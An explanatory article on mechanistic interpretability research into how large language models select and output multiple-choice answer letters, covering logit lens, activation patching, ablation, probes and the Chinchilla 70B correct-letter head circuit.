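# How Neurons and Circuits in Large Language Models Answer Multiple-Choice Questions

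## How a language model produces an answer letter, and how researchers trace it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers test these models heavily on multiple-choice questions, and the models often answer with a single letter. That letter has become a test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field of AI research that studies how the parts inside a network produce its outputs. Researchers have looked for the parts that produce the letter in models as small as GPT-2, with 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and as large as Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. In most of their experiments, the model answers without writing out any reasoning first.

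Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, built a set of deliberately easy questions for this purpose. One of them states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and offers four options. With the right answer in second place, the options might run:

A. grey
B. yellow
C. blue
D. pink

The model should output B. To do so, it has to work out which option text is right (yellow) and output the letter attached to that text. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) named the second task symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. It takes a person almost no effort, but it can be the harder of the two tasks for a language model.

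Robinson and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and it answered A. They put French beans first and pizza last, and it still answered A. To measure how consistently a model picks the same option text, they showed it every possible ordering of the options (24 for four options) and recorded the share on which it picked its most frequent choice. A model that ignores the texts scores about 25%. On 100 science questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25%, while Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on computer code, picked the same text under most orderings. The ability to match letters to option texts made a large difference to accuracy. On 500 science questions, GPT-3 got 41.4% right when it had to give a letter and 57.4% when the researchers scored each option text separately. Codex did better by letter, with 83.0% against 65.6%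 by text.

So a wrong letter has at least two possible causes. *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, by Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, objects to the multiple-choice format because it mixes reasoning errors with failures of symbol binding. The corn question avoids this problem by making the reasoning trivial. Every model that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested could produce the word "yellow" when asked for the colour without options. Some of the same models did badly when they had to give a letter, so the format must have caused those errors.

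### From tokens to logits

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An option letter is usually a token of its own. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as a code for the token itself. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore just a sum, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and after the last layer it looks like this:

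$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{token}} + \sum_{\ell}\Big[\,m_\ell + \sum_{i} h_\ell^{\,i}\Big]$$

Here $h_\ell^{\,i}$ is the output of attention head $i$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's feed-forward block, or MLP. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs add their outputs to the same vector.

Attention heads copy information from one position to another. At each position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, which encodes what the position looks for, a key, which encodes what it offers for matching, and a value, which is the content to copy. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ it can reach, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values accordingly:

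$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors and $W_O$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. Suppose that the scaled scores from the end of the prompt are 3 for the token B and 0 for A, C and D, and leave all other tokens aside. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives B a weight of 0.87 and each of the others 0.04. The head then copies almost nothing but B's value. Where a head attends and what it copies from there are separate matters, and the matrices that set them are separate too.

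An MLP processes each position separately. It consists of many neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has entries. Each neuron has input weights, which determine how strongly it activates on the current vector, and an output vector, which it multiplies by its activation and adds to the stream. A neuron whose output vector points towards "B" therefore raises the score of B whenever it is active.

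After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream at the final position (the last token of the prompt) and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. This produces a logit, or raw score, for each possible next token, and a final softmax converts the logits to probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

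Each position can read only itself and earlier positions, because the model has to predict text it has not yet seen. In "B. yellow" the letter comes before the word, so no information about this "yellow" can reach the position of its own letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* that Chinchilla therefore cannot store an answer's text at the position of its letter and has to join the two at a later position. A letter's position can still hold information about earlier options. C comes after both "grey" and "yellow", so the vector there could in principle record that the right answer has already appeared.

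The order of the prompt matters for the same reason. The paper *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tests models on two formats, one with the question first and one with the options first. In the options-first format, no position inside the options can reflect the question, so any judgement about which option is right has to form after the options end.

### The logit lens and direct logit attribution

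Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, researchers can compute logits from the stream before the final layer. The logit lens, also known as vocabulary projection, takes the stream after a middle layer, rescales it as the model would at the end, and multiplies it by the output matrix. This gives the logits the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. For the corn question, a researcher would plot the logits of A, B, C and D at the final position after each layer and look for the layer where B's logit rises clearly above the others. The method needs no training and takes very little computation.

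The logit lens assumes that middle layers represent information in the same way as the last layer, which they may not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while a version with a trained correction for each layer gave sensible predictions much earlier. An uninterpretable result is therefore weak evidence that a layer holds nothing relevant. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that some layers determined the answer slightly before the lens could show it.

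Direct logit attribution applies the same matrix to the output of a single head or MLP instead of the whole stream. If a component writes the vector $f$, its direct contribution to the logits is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}}\, W_U f$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and RMS (root mean square) is the factor by which the model rescales the final stream. Lieberum and colleagues subtract one more quantity. A head that raises all four letters equally does nothing to choose between them, so they take away the head's average contribution to A, B, C and D and call what remains the net effect. Suppose a head adds the amounts in the first row below. Their mean is 0.5.

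| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the logit | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Net effect | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The head favours B by 0.9. The subtraction hides components that make the model output a letter, whichever it is, instead of an ordinary word. Subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary would show those components too, but would mix them up with the ones that pick the right letter, which Lieberum and colleagues wanted to find.

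Attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the output. For example, one head might carry "yellow" to the final position, where a later head uses it to find the letter B. If the first head writes nothing in the direction of the letters, it scores zero, even though the model would fail without it. The formula also holds the rescaling factor fixed, which is a fair approximation for one component among thousands but a poor one when several of the last layers are deleted, because those layers contribute most of the stream's final size.

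### Activation patching

The logit lens and direct attribution only observe a run. Activation patching interferes with one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a recipe that starts from two prompts with one relevant difference between them. For the corn question the clean prompt could have yellow second, so that the answer is B, and the corrupted prompt could swap yellow and grey, so that the answer is A. The researcher then proceeds as follows:

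1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved value, for example the residual stream at the final position after layer 20.
3. Let the rest of the run go ahead and record the logits of A and B.
4. Repeat for other layers, heads or MLPs.

If overwriting the stream after layer 10 leaves the answer at A, but overwriting it after layer 20 changes the answer to B, then the information that determines the letter reached the final position between those layers. Wiegreffe and colleagues keep only pairs of prompts where the model answers both correctly and the two answers are different letters.

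How much of the behaviour did a patch bring back? The usual measure is faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the logit of B is 8 on the clean prompt, 2 on the corrupted prompt, and 5 on the corrupted prompt with the patch, then $F = (5-2)/(8-2) = 0.5$, so the patch restored half of the gap. A value of 0 means the patch restored none of the gap, and 1 means it restored all of it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio to score a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections that is supposed to account for a behaviour. For a circuit, 1 means that the circuit by itself matches the full model, and 0 means that it matches a model with every component knocked out.

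Faithfulness can exceed 1 or fall below 0. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports such values unchanged and, following an earlier convention, counts a circuit as faithful at 85% or above. Some older work divides the circuit's score by the full model's score without subtracting a baseline. With the numbers above, that method would give 5/8, or 62.5%, for the same patch, so percentages from different papers are not always comparable.

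In practice, the quantity in the formula is more often a logit difference, such as the logit of B minus that of A, than a single logit. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most because components add to it roughly linearly. Probabilities are less linear, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can also mislead. On a corrupted prompt the model strongly favours the wrong letter, so a patch that merely breaks something will lower that letter's logit and look like progress towards the right one. Checking the logits separately helps detect this.

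The direction of the patch also matters. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and putting corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Suppose two heads can each supply the letter without the other. Noising either one alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the letter, so both heads would appear to have no role. If the model instead needs both heads at once, denoising either one alone would not restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe redundancy like that in the first case, where backup heads become active when another head fails. They cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so a head that contributes 1 logit would appear to contribute 0.3.

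Overwriting a head's output normally changes every later component that reads it, and the resulting change in the model's output is the head's total effect. To isolate the direct effect, the researcher changes only what the final output step receives from that head and leaves the input of every other component alone. The final step's input is a sum, so the researcher can subtract the head's old output and add the new one. The head that fetches "yellow" for a later head would have a direct effect near zero and a large total effect. Some heads instead have a large direct effect on the logits and a smaller total effect, because later layers partly cancel their contribution.

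Patching cannot find a component that behaves identically on both prompts. Swapping yellow and grey leaves the question and the text of the right option unchanged, so the experiment will find parts that track where "yellow" appears and which letter goes with it, but miss any part that works out corn's colour. To find those parts, one could change the first sentence to "Corn is grey" and leave the options alone. Because the pair of prompts determines which components an experiment can find, it helps to read a paper's choice of prompts before its results.

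### Removing a component: zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers use ablation to test what happens when a component stops contributing. They can stop it in several ways, which are not equivalent tests.

Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value for the layers that receive it, and it can push the model into states that no real prompt would produce. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation substitutes its output on one other prompt, which makes it a form of patching. Mueller and colleagues favour values from another prompt because the component does produce them. Some researchers have added random noise to the input, but Heimersheim and Nanda report that this has gone out of use, in part because the noise sometimes fails to disrupt the answer.

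Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that zero ablation deletes everything a component contributes, while mean and resample ablation delete only what varies from prompt to prompt. For example, a head might always add 2 to the logit of each letter and a further 1 to the right one. Zero ablation removes both contributions. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over prompts, which is 2.25 for every letter if the right answers are spread evenly over A to D. This removes the preference for the right letter but keeps the push towards letters in general. By choosing a kind of ablation, the researcher also decides, perhaps without realising it, whether that push counts as part of answering a multiple-choice question.

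A faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and how it is tested. Miller and colleagues retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. In the original test, which used mean ablation of whole components, the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. When they ablated the connections between components instead, the median score rose well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Even under a single method, scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) likewise found that the metric and the way prompts were corrupted could change the conclusions, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

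All of these interventions are slow. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the compute they need grows linearly with the number of components. Testing each head and MLP of Chinchilla separately at just one position would take 5,200 runs per pair of prompts. Researchers therefore often screen components first with gradient-based estimates such as integrated gradients, or use an algorithm to search for a circuit, and run full interventions only on the most promising candidates.

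### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. To test whether the final token position already encodes the right answer after layer 15, researchers could collect the residual stream there for many questions, label each vector with the position of the right option, and fit a matrix that maps vectors to the four classes. If the probe's accuracy on new questions is well above 25%, the information is present in a form that a linear readout can extract. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

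Probes help researchers work out when information becomes available in the model. Using probes, Wong and colleagues could read the position of the winning option right after the last option ends, but its letter only later.

A probe with high accuracy may simply have memorised which words go with which label. Control tasks guard against this by giving words random labels and checking that the probe then does poorly. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that it may be present in a form that no linear classifier can extract.

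The larger problem is that a probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the residual stream at the last layer recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, or 37 times chance, on trials where the model had output a wrong one.

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early approach: remove the probe's direction from the activations and measure how far the model's performance drops. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes a finer comparison in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It splits a true/false probe into many features (directions in activation space that represent recognisable concepts) and deletes them in groups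 of equal size. Deleting features that were important to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers. Deleting features important only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%, which suggests that the probe relied on many features the model hardly used.

Information that can be read from a model's activations affects its output more in some models than in others. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) could read the relation between a concept and its parent category from Llama 3.1 8B and also change the model's word predictions through it. In Qwen3 14B, the relation was often readable, but the same kind of intervention had little effect. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found that some middle-layer activations affected the count although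 a probe could barely read it from them. A map of probe accuracy by layer is a good guide to where to patch, but it is not a substitute for patching.

### Why researchers use multiple-choice questions

All of these methods are harder to use with free-form answers. A model asked for corn's colour might begin with "yellow", "Yellow", "It" or "Corn", and the measured logit would depend on which opening the researcher chose. A multiple-choice prompt puts the answer into one token at a known position. Robinson and colleagues also list practical advantages. One run of the model scores all the options, whereas scoring $n$ option texts separately takes $n$ or even $2n$ runs, and researchers don't have to correct for differences in text length.

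The wrong answers are also fixed in advance, so a logit difference or a net effect over A to D is well defined.

Multiple-choice questions suit patching mainly because matched prompts are easy to make. Moving "yellow" from second place to third changes the right letter but leaves the question the same. Replacing the letters changes the output token while the text of every option stays in place. Wiegreffe and colleagues made twelve versions of each question, putting the right answer in each of the four places with each of three sets of symbols (A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4). A model that always answers A gets exactly 25% under this scheme, so a fixed preference for one letter doesn't raise its score above chance. Changing the order and the symbols separately also lets researchers distinguish the effect of an option's place in the list from the effect of the letter in front of it, which ordinary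 questions confound.

The format still needs some care because a tokenizer may treat "B" with a space before it and "B" without one as different tokens, and a model may split its probability between them. Lieberum and colleagues ended their prompts with an opening bracket so that the next token would be the bare letter. The format also limits how widely the results apply. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers runs once for every token it writes, and each later run can use what the earlier ones produced. The model may then produce its final letter mostly by copying a conclusion it has already written, in which case the components that output the letter could be far from the ones that solved the problem.

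## Chinchilla 70B: the attention heads that output the correct letter

Until 2023, researchers had traced circuits mainly in small language models such as GPT-2. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the same methods on Chinchilla 70B, which is about 600 times as large. They studied how the model gets from identifying the correct option's text to outputting its letter. Later studies of how models produce the answer letter build on their findings.

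The questions came from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. The team first tested three sizes of Chinchilla, with five solved examples before each question. They scored every model twice, once by the letter it ranked highest and once by the option text it ranked highest.

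| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by option text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored at chance when judged by the answer's letter, but seven points above chance when judged by its text. It seems to have learned some of the answers without being able to give their letters. But seven points is a small margin, and a text can also score well just because it reads naturally. A second test gives better evidence because its questions need no knowledge, such as which of four options corresponds to the word fragment "concent", when one of them is "concent". Only the 70-billion-parameter model did better than guessing on this test.

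On this test, the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right letter) averaged ln 4, or about 1.39, for both smaller models. A model that spreads its probability evenly over A, B, C and D has the same loss. The smaller models had learned that the answer should be one of the four letters, but not how to choose between them.

Matching letters to texts does not require 70 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller models had simply seen too few multiple-choice questions in training, and later models support this explanation. For example, Wiegreffe and colleagues could use a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters because it answered by letter well above chance.

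### The search for the output components

For the circuit search, the team kept only six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla 70B did particularly well, assuming that a circuit is easier to find where it works. They also dropped the solved examples from the prompts. Each prompt began with a sentence about a knowledgeable AI that answers questions on the topic, followed by the question, the four options with their letters in brackets, and "Answer: (".

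They then computed the net direct effect of each of the 5,200 heads and MLPs on the correct letter's logit, which took only one ordinary run per prompt. Averaged over 128 prompts, a few components had moderately large effects and most had tiny ones. Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs), less than 1% of them all, accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. The 80% is not a share of the final logit, because it leaves out components that consistently lower the correct letter's logit.

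To test whether these 45 components carry the answer, the team took two questions with different correct letters, such as C for the first and B for the second. They ran the model on the first question but replaced the outputs of all 45 components with their outputs on the second. If these components carry the answer, the model should then output B. As a baseline, the team scored the model's ordinary run on the second question against the first question's answer, which shows how badly a model does when its answer belongs to a different question. The patched model recovered most of Chinchilla's normal performance on the second question, measured by both loss and accuracy.

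This is strong evidence about the last stage of the process but much weaker evidence about the earlier stages, because the model had produced those 45 outputs with all its other parts intact. Lieberum and colleagues describe the components that such a patch finds as a cross-section of the circuit, meaning that the information passes through them on its way to the output, wherever it came from.

Most of the 13 MLPs contributed strongly when one or two particular letters were correct, and did little for the other letters or even worked against them. Which neurons were responsible remains unknown, because the team treated each MLP as a single unit, although an MLP in a model of this size has many thousands of neurons. A handful of neurons that promote B would look the same in this analysis as a faint preference for B spread over thousands. The team recommended that later work analyze individual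 neurons or groups of neurons instead.

### Four kinds of attention head

The 32 heads are easier to interpret, because a researcher can see where each one attends. Attention weights alone can mislead, however. A head may put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, in which case it copies almost nothing. The team therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector at that position. Seen from the final position, the heads fell into four rough groups:

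- Correct-letter heads attend to the letter of the right option, whichever letter that is.
- Uniform heads spread their attention about evenly over the four letters.
- Single-letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, for example always to B.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens of the prompt. They sit late in the network, and the team guessed that they strengthen information that has already reached the final position.

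The groups have no sharp boundaries, and a few heads fit none of them. Single-letter heads are the oddest, because most of them seemed to behave the same way whichever answer was right, and a head that always copies B cannot by itself select between B and C. Several such heads might do so together, but the team did not investigate this. A head fixed on D is a special case, because the model has already read the first three options when it reaches D, and if none of them is right, D must be.

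Only the correct-letter heads seem to implement a general method for answering multiple-choice questions. One of them, L40 H62 (head 62 in layer 40), had the largest direct effect of any head in the model.

### From the option text to the letter

A correct-letter head attends to the right letter, so information about which letter is right must already have reached it. These output heads attend to the letters and not to the option texts. Lieberum and colleagues had considered a different design plausible, in which the model would copy each letter forward onto its option text and then, at the end of the prompt, find the right text and read the letter from it.

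The position of B cannot contain information about the "yellow" that follows it, so the head cannot identify B as the correct letter by finding "yellow" there. Most likely, the model has already selected the second option by layer 40, and the head attends to the letters only to retrieve the matching one.

To find where that information comes from, the team looked for components that influence the queries of the correct-letter heads. They replaced each earlier component's output at the final position with its output on another question, but only in the input from which a correct-letter head computes its query. Then they checked whether the head's attention moved to the other question's correct letter.

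L24 H18 had the clearest and most consistent effect. It attends from the final position to the last tokens of the correct option's text, as do L19 H51 and L26 H20. The team named such heads content gatherers. Sometimes a content gatherer splits its attention between two options, as one would expect if the model is uncertain. Three more heads, L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56, also influenced the queries but attended mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt. They may clean up or strengthen the information that content gatherers move to the final position.

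For the corn question, where yellow is option B, the proposed circuit works like this:

1. At the position of each option letter, MLPs in the early and middle layers strengthen the information about which letter stands there.
2. Content-gatherer heads such as L24 H18 attend from the final position to the end of "yellow" and copy information from it to the final position.
3. Correct-letter heads such as L40 H62 compute their queries from the final position, which now holds that information. Their queries match the key at B.
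4. They copy the identity of B to the final position, which raises the logit of B.
5. Amplification heads may raise it further.

Step 4 follows from the direct effects and attention patterns, while step 5 is a guess. For step 1, the team took the residual stream at each letter's position and calculated what a correct-letter head would add to the logits if it attended only there. The effect grew steadily with depth, came mostly from MLPs after layer 15, and was the same whichever option was right. Different correct-letter heads relied on different MLPs, so this part of the circuit is diffuse.

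The biggest gap is in step 2, where L24 H18 needs a query that somehow reflects what the question asks in order to attend to "yellow". Lieberum and colleagues speculated, but did not test, that the query is a compressed form of the question, which the head matches against compressed forms of the options. Their circuit therefore explains how the model outputs the letter of the option it has chosen, but not how it chooses that option.

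*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) later explained part of this step in open models. It put a persuasive passage for a wrong answer before factual questions and looked for heads whose normal output would restore the right answer. In Llama 3 8B, head L17 H24 stood out. It attends from the final position to the line break at the end of an option and copies a code identifying that option. The line break comes after both the option's letter and its text, so it can hold information about both. One direction in the vectors at the line breaks largely determined which option the head attended to, and the persuasive passage changed the vectors along that direction.

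Sun and colleagues regard these heads as closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct-letter heads. The heads also affect the model's answers when nobody is trying to persuade it. In a test with three options, one of which said that the answer could not be determined, the researchers copied the output of L17 H24 from a prompt with enough evidence into a prompt without enough. In 44.6% of cases, the model switched to the answer that the evidence supported. Heads of this kind seem to be common. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) found heads that pick out the line break after the right option in 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It is unknown whether Chinchilla's content gatherers copy a similar code.

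### An exception to the masking argument

The argument from causal masking (no position can read later ones) has a loophole, which Lieberum and colleagues point out themselves. A head could use what a letter's position holds about earlier options to find the right letter without any help from a content gatherer. It would ignore every letter that comes after the right option and, among the remaining letters, prefer the one with the most wrong options before it. With yellow in second place:

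| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the right option already appeared? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Wrong options so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attention score | 0 | 1 | ignored | ignored |

B gets the highest score. The method also works when the right option is in another position. If the right option comes first, A is the only letter left, and if it comes last, D scores highest because three wrong options precede it. One head, L30 H45, seems to do something like this. The information required for this is also available in at least some other models, since Wong and colleagues found that the vectors at the letters in Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 differ according to whether the preceding option was right.

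In the correct-letter heads, such counting probably plays little part. The evidence comes from splitting their queries and keys into parts. For 1,024 prompts, the team collected each head's query at the final position and its keys at the four letters. They wrote each vector as an average over the whole set plus a remainder that varies, $q = \bar q + \delta_q$ and $k = \bar k + \delta_k$. The attention score then has four terms:

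$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k \;+\; \delta_q \cdot \bar k \;+\; \bar q \cdot \delta_k \;+\; \delta_q \cdot \delta_k$$

Within one prompt, the first two terms are the same for all four letters, so they cannot favour any of them. The third term compares an unchanging query with keys that vary. Counting would show up in this term, because the letters' keys would identify the right one and the head could use the same query every time. In the correct-letter heads, however, only the fourth term carried significant information about the right letter. The choice therefore depends on a query that changes from question to question, which fits the account in which content gatherers supply the query's information. These heads attend almost only to option letters, and the team suspected that the constant part of the query, $\bar q$, picks out letters from all other tokens.

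### Queries and keys in three dimensions

To make it easier to study what the varying parts of the queries and keys encode, the team applied singular value decomposition to them together. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In every correct-letter head, three directions captured roughly 65% to 80% of the variation.

The discarded 20% to 35% did not matter for choosing the letter. The heads' direct effects barely changed when the team reduced each query and key to three numbers. The team also computed attention patterns from the reduced queries and keys of one question and patched them into a run on another. These patterns shifted the answer as well as patterns from the full vectors did.

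Plotted in three dimensions, the keys of L40 H62 form four tight clusters, one per letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. When the right answer is B, the query points towards the cluster of B keys. The queries scatter more widely than the keys, which the team attributed to the model's uncertainty about the answer. In every correct-letter head, however, the average vectors of at least two letters overlapped considerably.

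The number three is not very surprising, because any four points fit into three dimensions once their average is subtracted. If each of the four letters had a single fixed key, the keys would fit into three dimensions whatever they encoded. The more important finding is that the head's choice depends very little on anything else that varies in its queries and keys, such as the topic and the wording of the options.

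### "Second item" or "the letter B"?

In an ordinary prompt, B is always the second letter in the list, so these prompts can't show whether a key at B encodes "second item in a list" or "the letter B". Lieberum and colleagues first guessed, more generally, that the three dimensions encode the Nth item in a list. To test this, they changed the prompts and patched in attention patterns as before, using the three directions they had found on normal prompts.

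| Change to the prompts | Result |
|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons between the options instead of line breaks | Little difference |
| No introductory sentence | Little difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B, P | Patching recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers 1 to 4 | The model did poorly even without patching, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The result for random letters is the most useful because it shows that the three dimensions seem to encode both position in the list and the identities of A, B, C and D. Changing the letters would have made no difference if the dimensions encoded only position, but patching still recovered more than it should have if they encoded only the letters' identities.

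The geometry of the vectors supports this. With random letters, the query and key for the second item still pointed in roughly the same direction as the usual ones for B, but they were shorter. The attention score scales with the product of their lengths, so it falls quickly when both shrink. In the earlier example, a score of 3 gave B a weight of 0.87. If the query and key both shrink to half their length, the score drops to 0.75 and the weight to 0.41. The head still gives the right item the most weight, but it now copies more from the three wrong letters combined than from the right one.

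The failure with numbers is weaker evidence against the hypothesis. Chinchilla's tokenizer treats "(1)" as a single token, so the team had to change the format of the options and the end of the prompt, and count several spellings of each number as correct. The model did badly at this version of the task even with its activations unmodified. An informal check suggested that the heads put almost no attention on the numbers, but that their values there were intact, so they could have copied the right number if they had attended to it.

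The vectors are unlikely to encode an absolute position in the prompt, such as "attend to token 110". The two questions in each patching experiment differed in length, so their letters were at different token positions, and the patches still worked.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing the paper by Lieberum and colleagues, noted that if the second choice is always labelled B, a model does no better by distinguishing "look for B" from "look for the second choice". On this view, training with shuffled letters might produce cleaner features. Another comment there suggested that the features would still be somewhat messy, because a model can use several overlapping cues at once, including how many wrong answers came before.

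The team tried to describe what a correct-letter head does as a short computer program. The program reads an item number at each option letter and the number of the right item at the final position. It then finds the letter whose number matches best, looks up the token there, and raises that token's logit.

This description is good for the letters A to D, but it overstates how well the head handles other labels. A program that compares item numbers would work equally well for A, B, C, D and for V, X, Y, Z, but in the head the signal is weaker for unfamiliar letters and weaker still for numbers. If the options were labelled 1, 2, C and D, the program would treat all four alike, while the head might favour C and D whether or not they were right. The program's last two steps are also doubtful for other labels, because the three directions that suffice for the values of A to D failed for other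 letters, and the head may not be able to raise the logits of other labels at all. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that code can roughly describe a whole circuit, but that predicting how a head behaves on unusual prompts probably requires the underlying linear algebra.

### Backup behaviour and the missing effects

The team patched the 45 components one at a time to measure their total effects, which matched the direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the team could not satisfactorily explain. Total effects also varied widely between prompts. Oddly, when the right answer was B, almost every component had a negative total effect, so inserting its output from a question with the answer B made B less likely relative to the other letters.

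Researchers would normally use total effects to remove components whose contributions later layers cancel. Here the total effects were so confusing that the team kept all 45 components. The joint patch shows that the set as a whole carries the answer, but some components may contribute little.

The team suspected backup behaviour, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 in 2022. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured it in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They then replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and recorded how the direct effects of all later layers changed.

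In some cases a later attention layer contributed more when an earlier one was disabled, as layer 20 did to partly replace layer 18. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of whichever token currently has the highest one, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the token was disabled. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. In GPT-2, the suspected cause of such compensation was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But this Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause.

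Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent backup is not a reaction to damage. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of B, and a later neuron responds to that signal by subtracting 0.4. If a researcher deletes the head, the neuron no longer receives the signal and stops subtracting. The logit falls by 0.6 instead of 1.0, so the neuron appears to have made up for 0.4 of the loss, although it responds to its input in the same way as before.

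To tell this apart from a true emergency response, Ahmad and colleagues removed a signal gradually. They used true and false statements, and in each of four open models they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's verdict. They set the strength $\lambda$ of those neurons' signal to various levels from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured the contribution $E$ of later components. A component that switches on only in an emergency would stay flat and then jump. Most of the components they tested followed a straight line instead:

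$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the signal, and the slope $\gamma$ is how strongly the component responds to the signal. A negative $\gamma$ means the component counteracts the signal even in an undisturbed run. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers had picked components whose outputs visibly promote or suppress words for true and false, so the proportions would differ in a random sample.

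Nobody has repeated this experiment on Chinchilla 70B or on option letters. If the same holds there, a component that always opposes the correct-letter heads could explain the gap between their direct and total effects. Lieberum and colleagues worried that backup behaviour is an artefact of patching and irrelevant to the undisturbed model, but a component like this would be part of the circuit. A head's smaller total effect would then be the better measure of how much it moves the answer. The negative effects for B would remain puzzling, because the opposing components would have to subtract more than the heads add.

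### A closed model and six easy topics

The study used six topics on which Chinchilla does well, which limits what it can show about mistakes. When Chinchilla outputs a wrong letter, a content gatherer may have attended to the wrong option, or a correct-letter head may have fetched the wrong letter for the right option. The study does not show how often either happens. The team found largely the same components on the synthetic questions about word fragments, so the circuit extends to at least one other kind of question.

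Early on, the team also found several components that make the model answer with a letter at all. Net effects leave these components out, and the team did not investigate them further.

Chinchilla is also a closed model, so outside researchers cannot check the results or try new prompts on it. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead used open models from the Olmo, Llama and Qwen families to look for the layers that select and promote a letter. Wong and colleagues asked whether Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 select an option before they output its letter.

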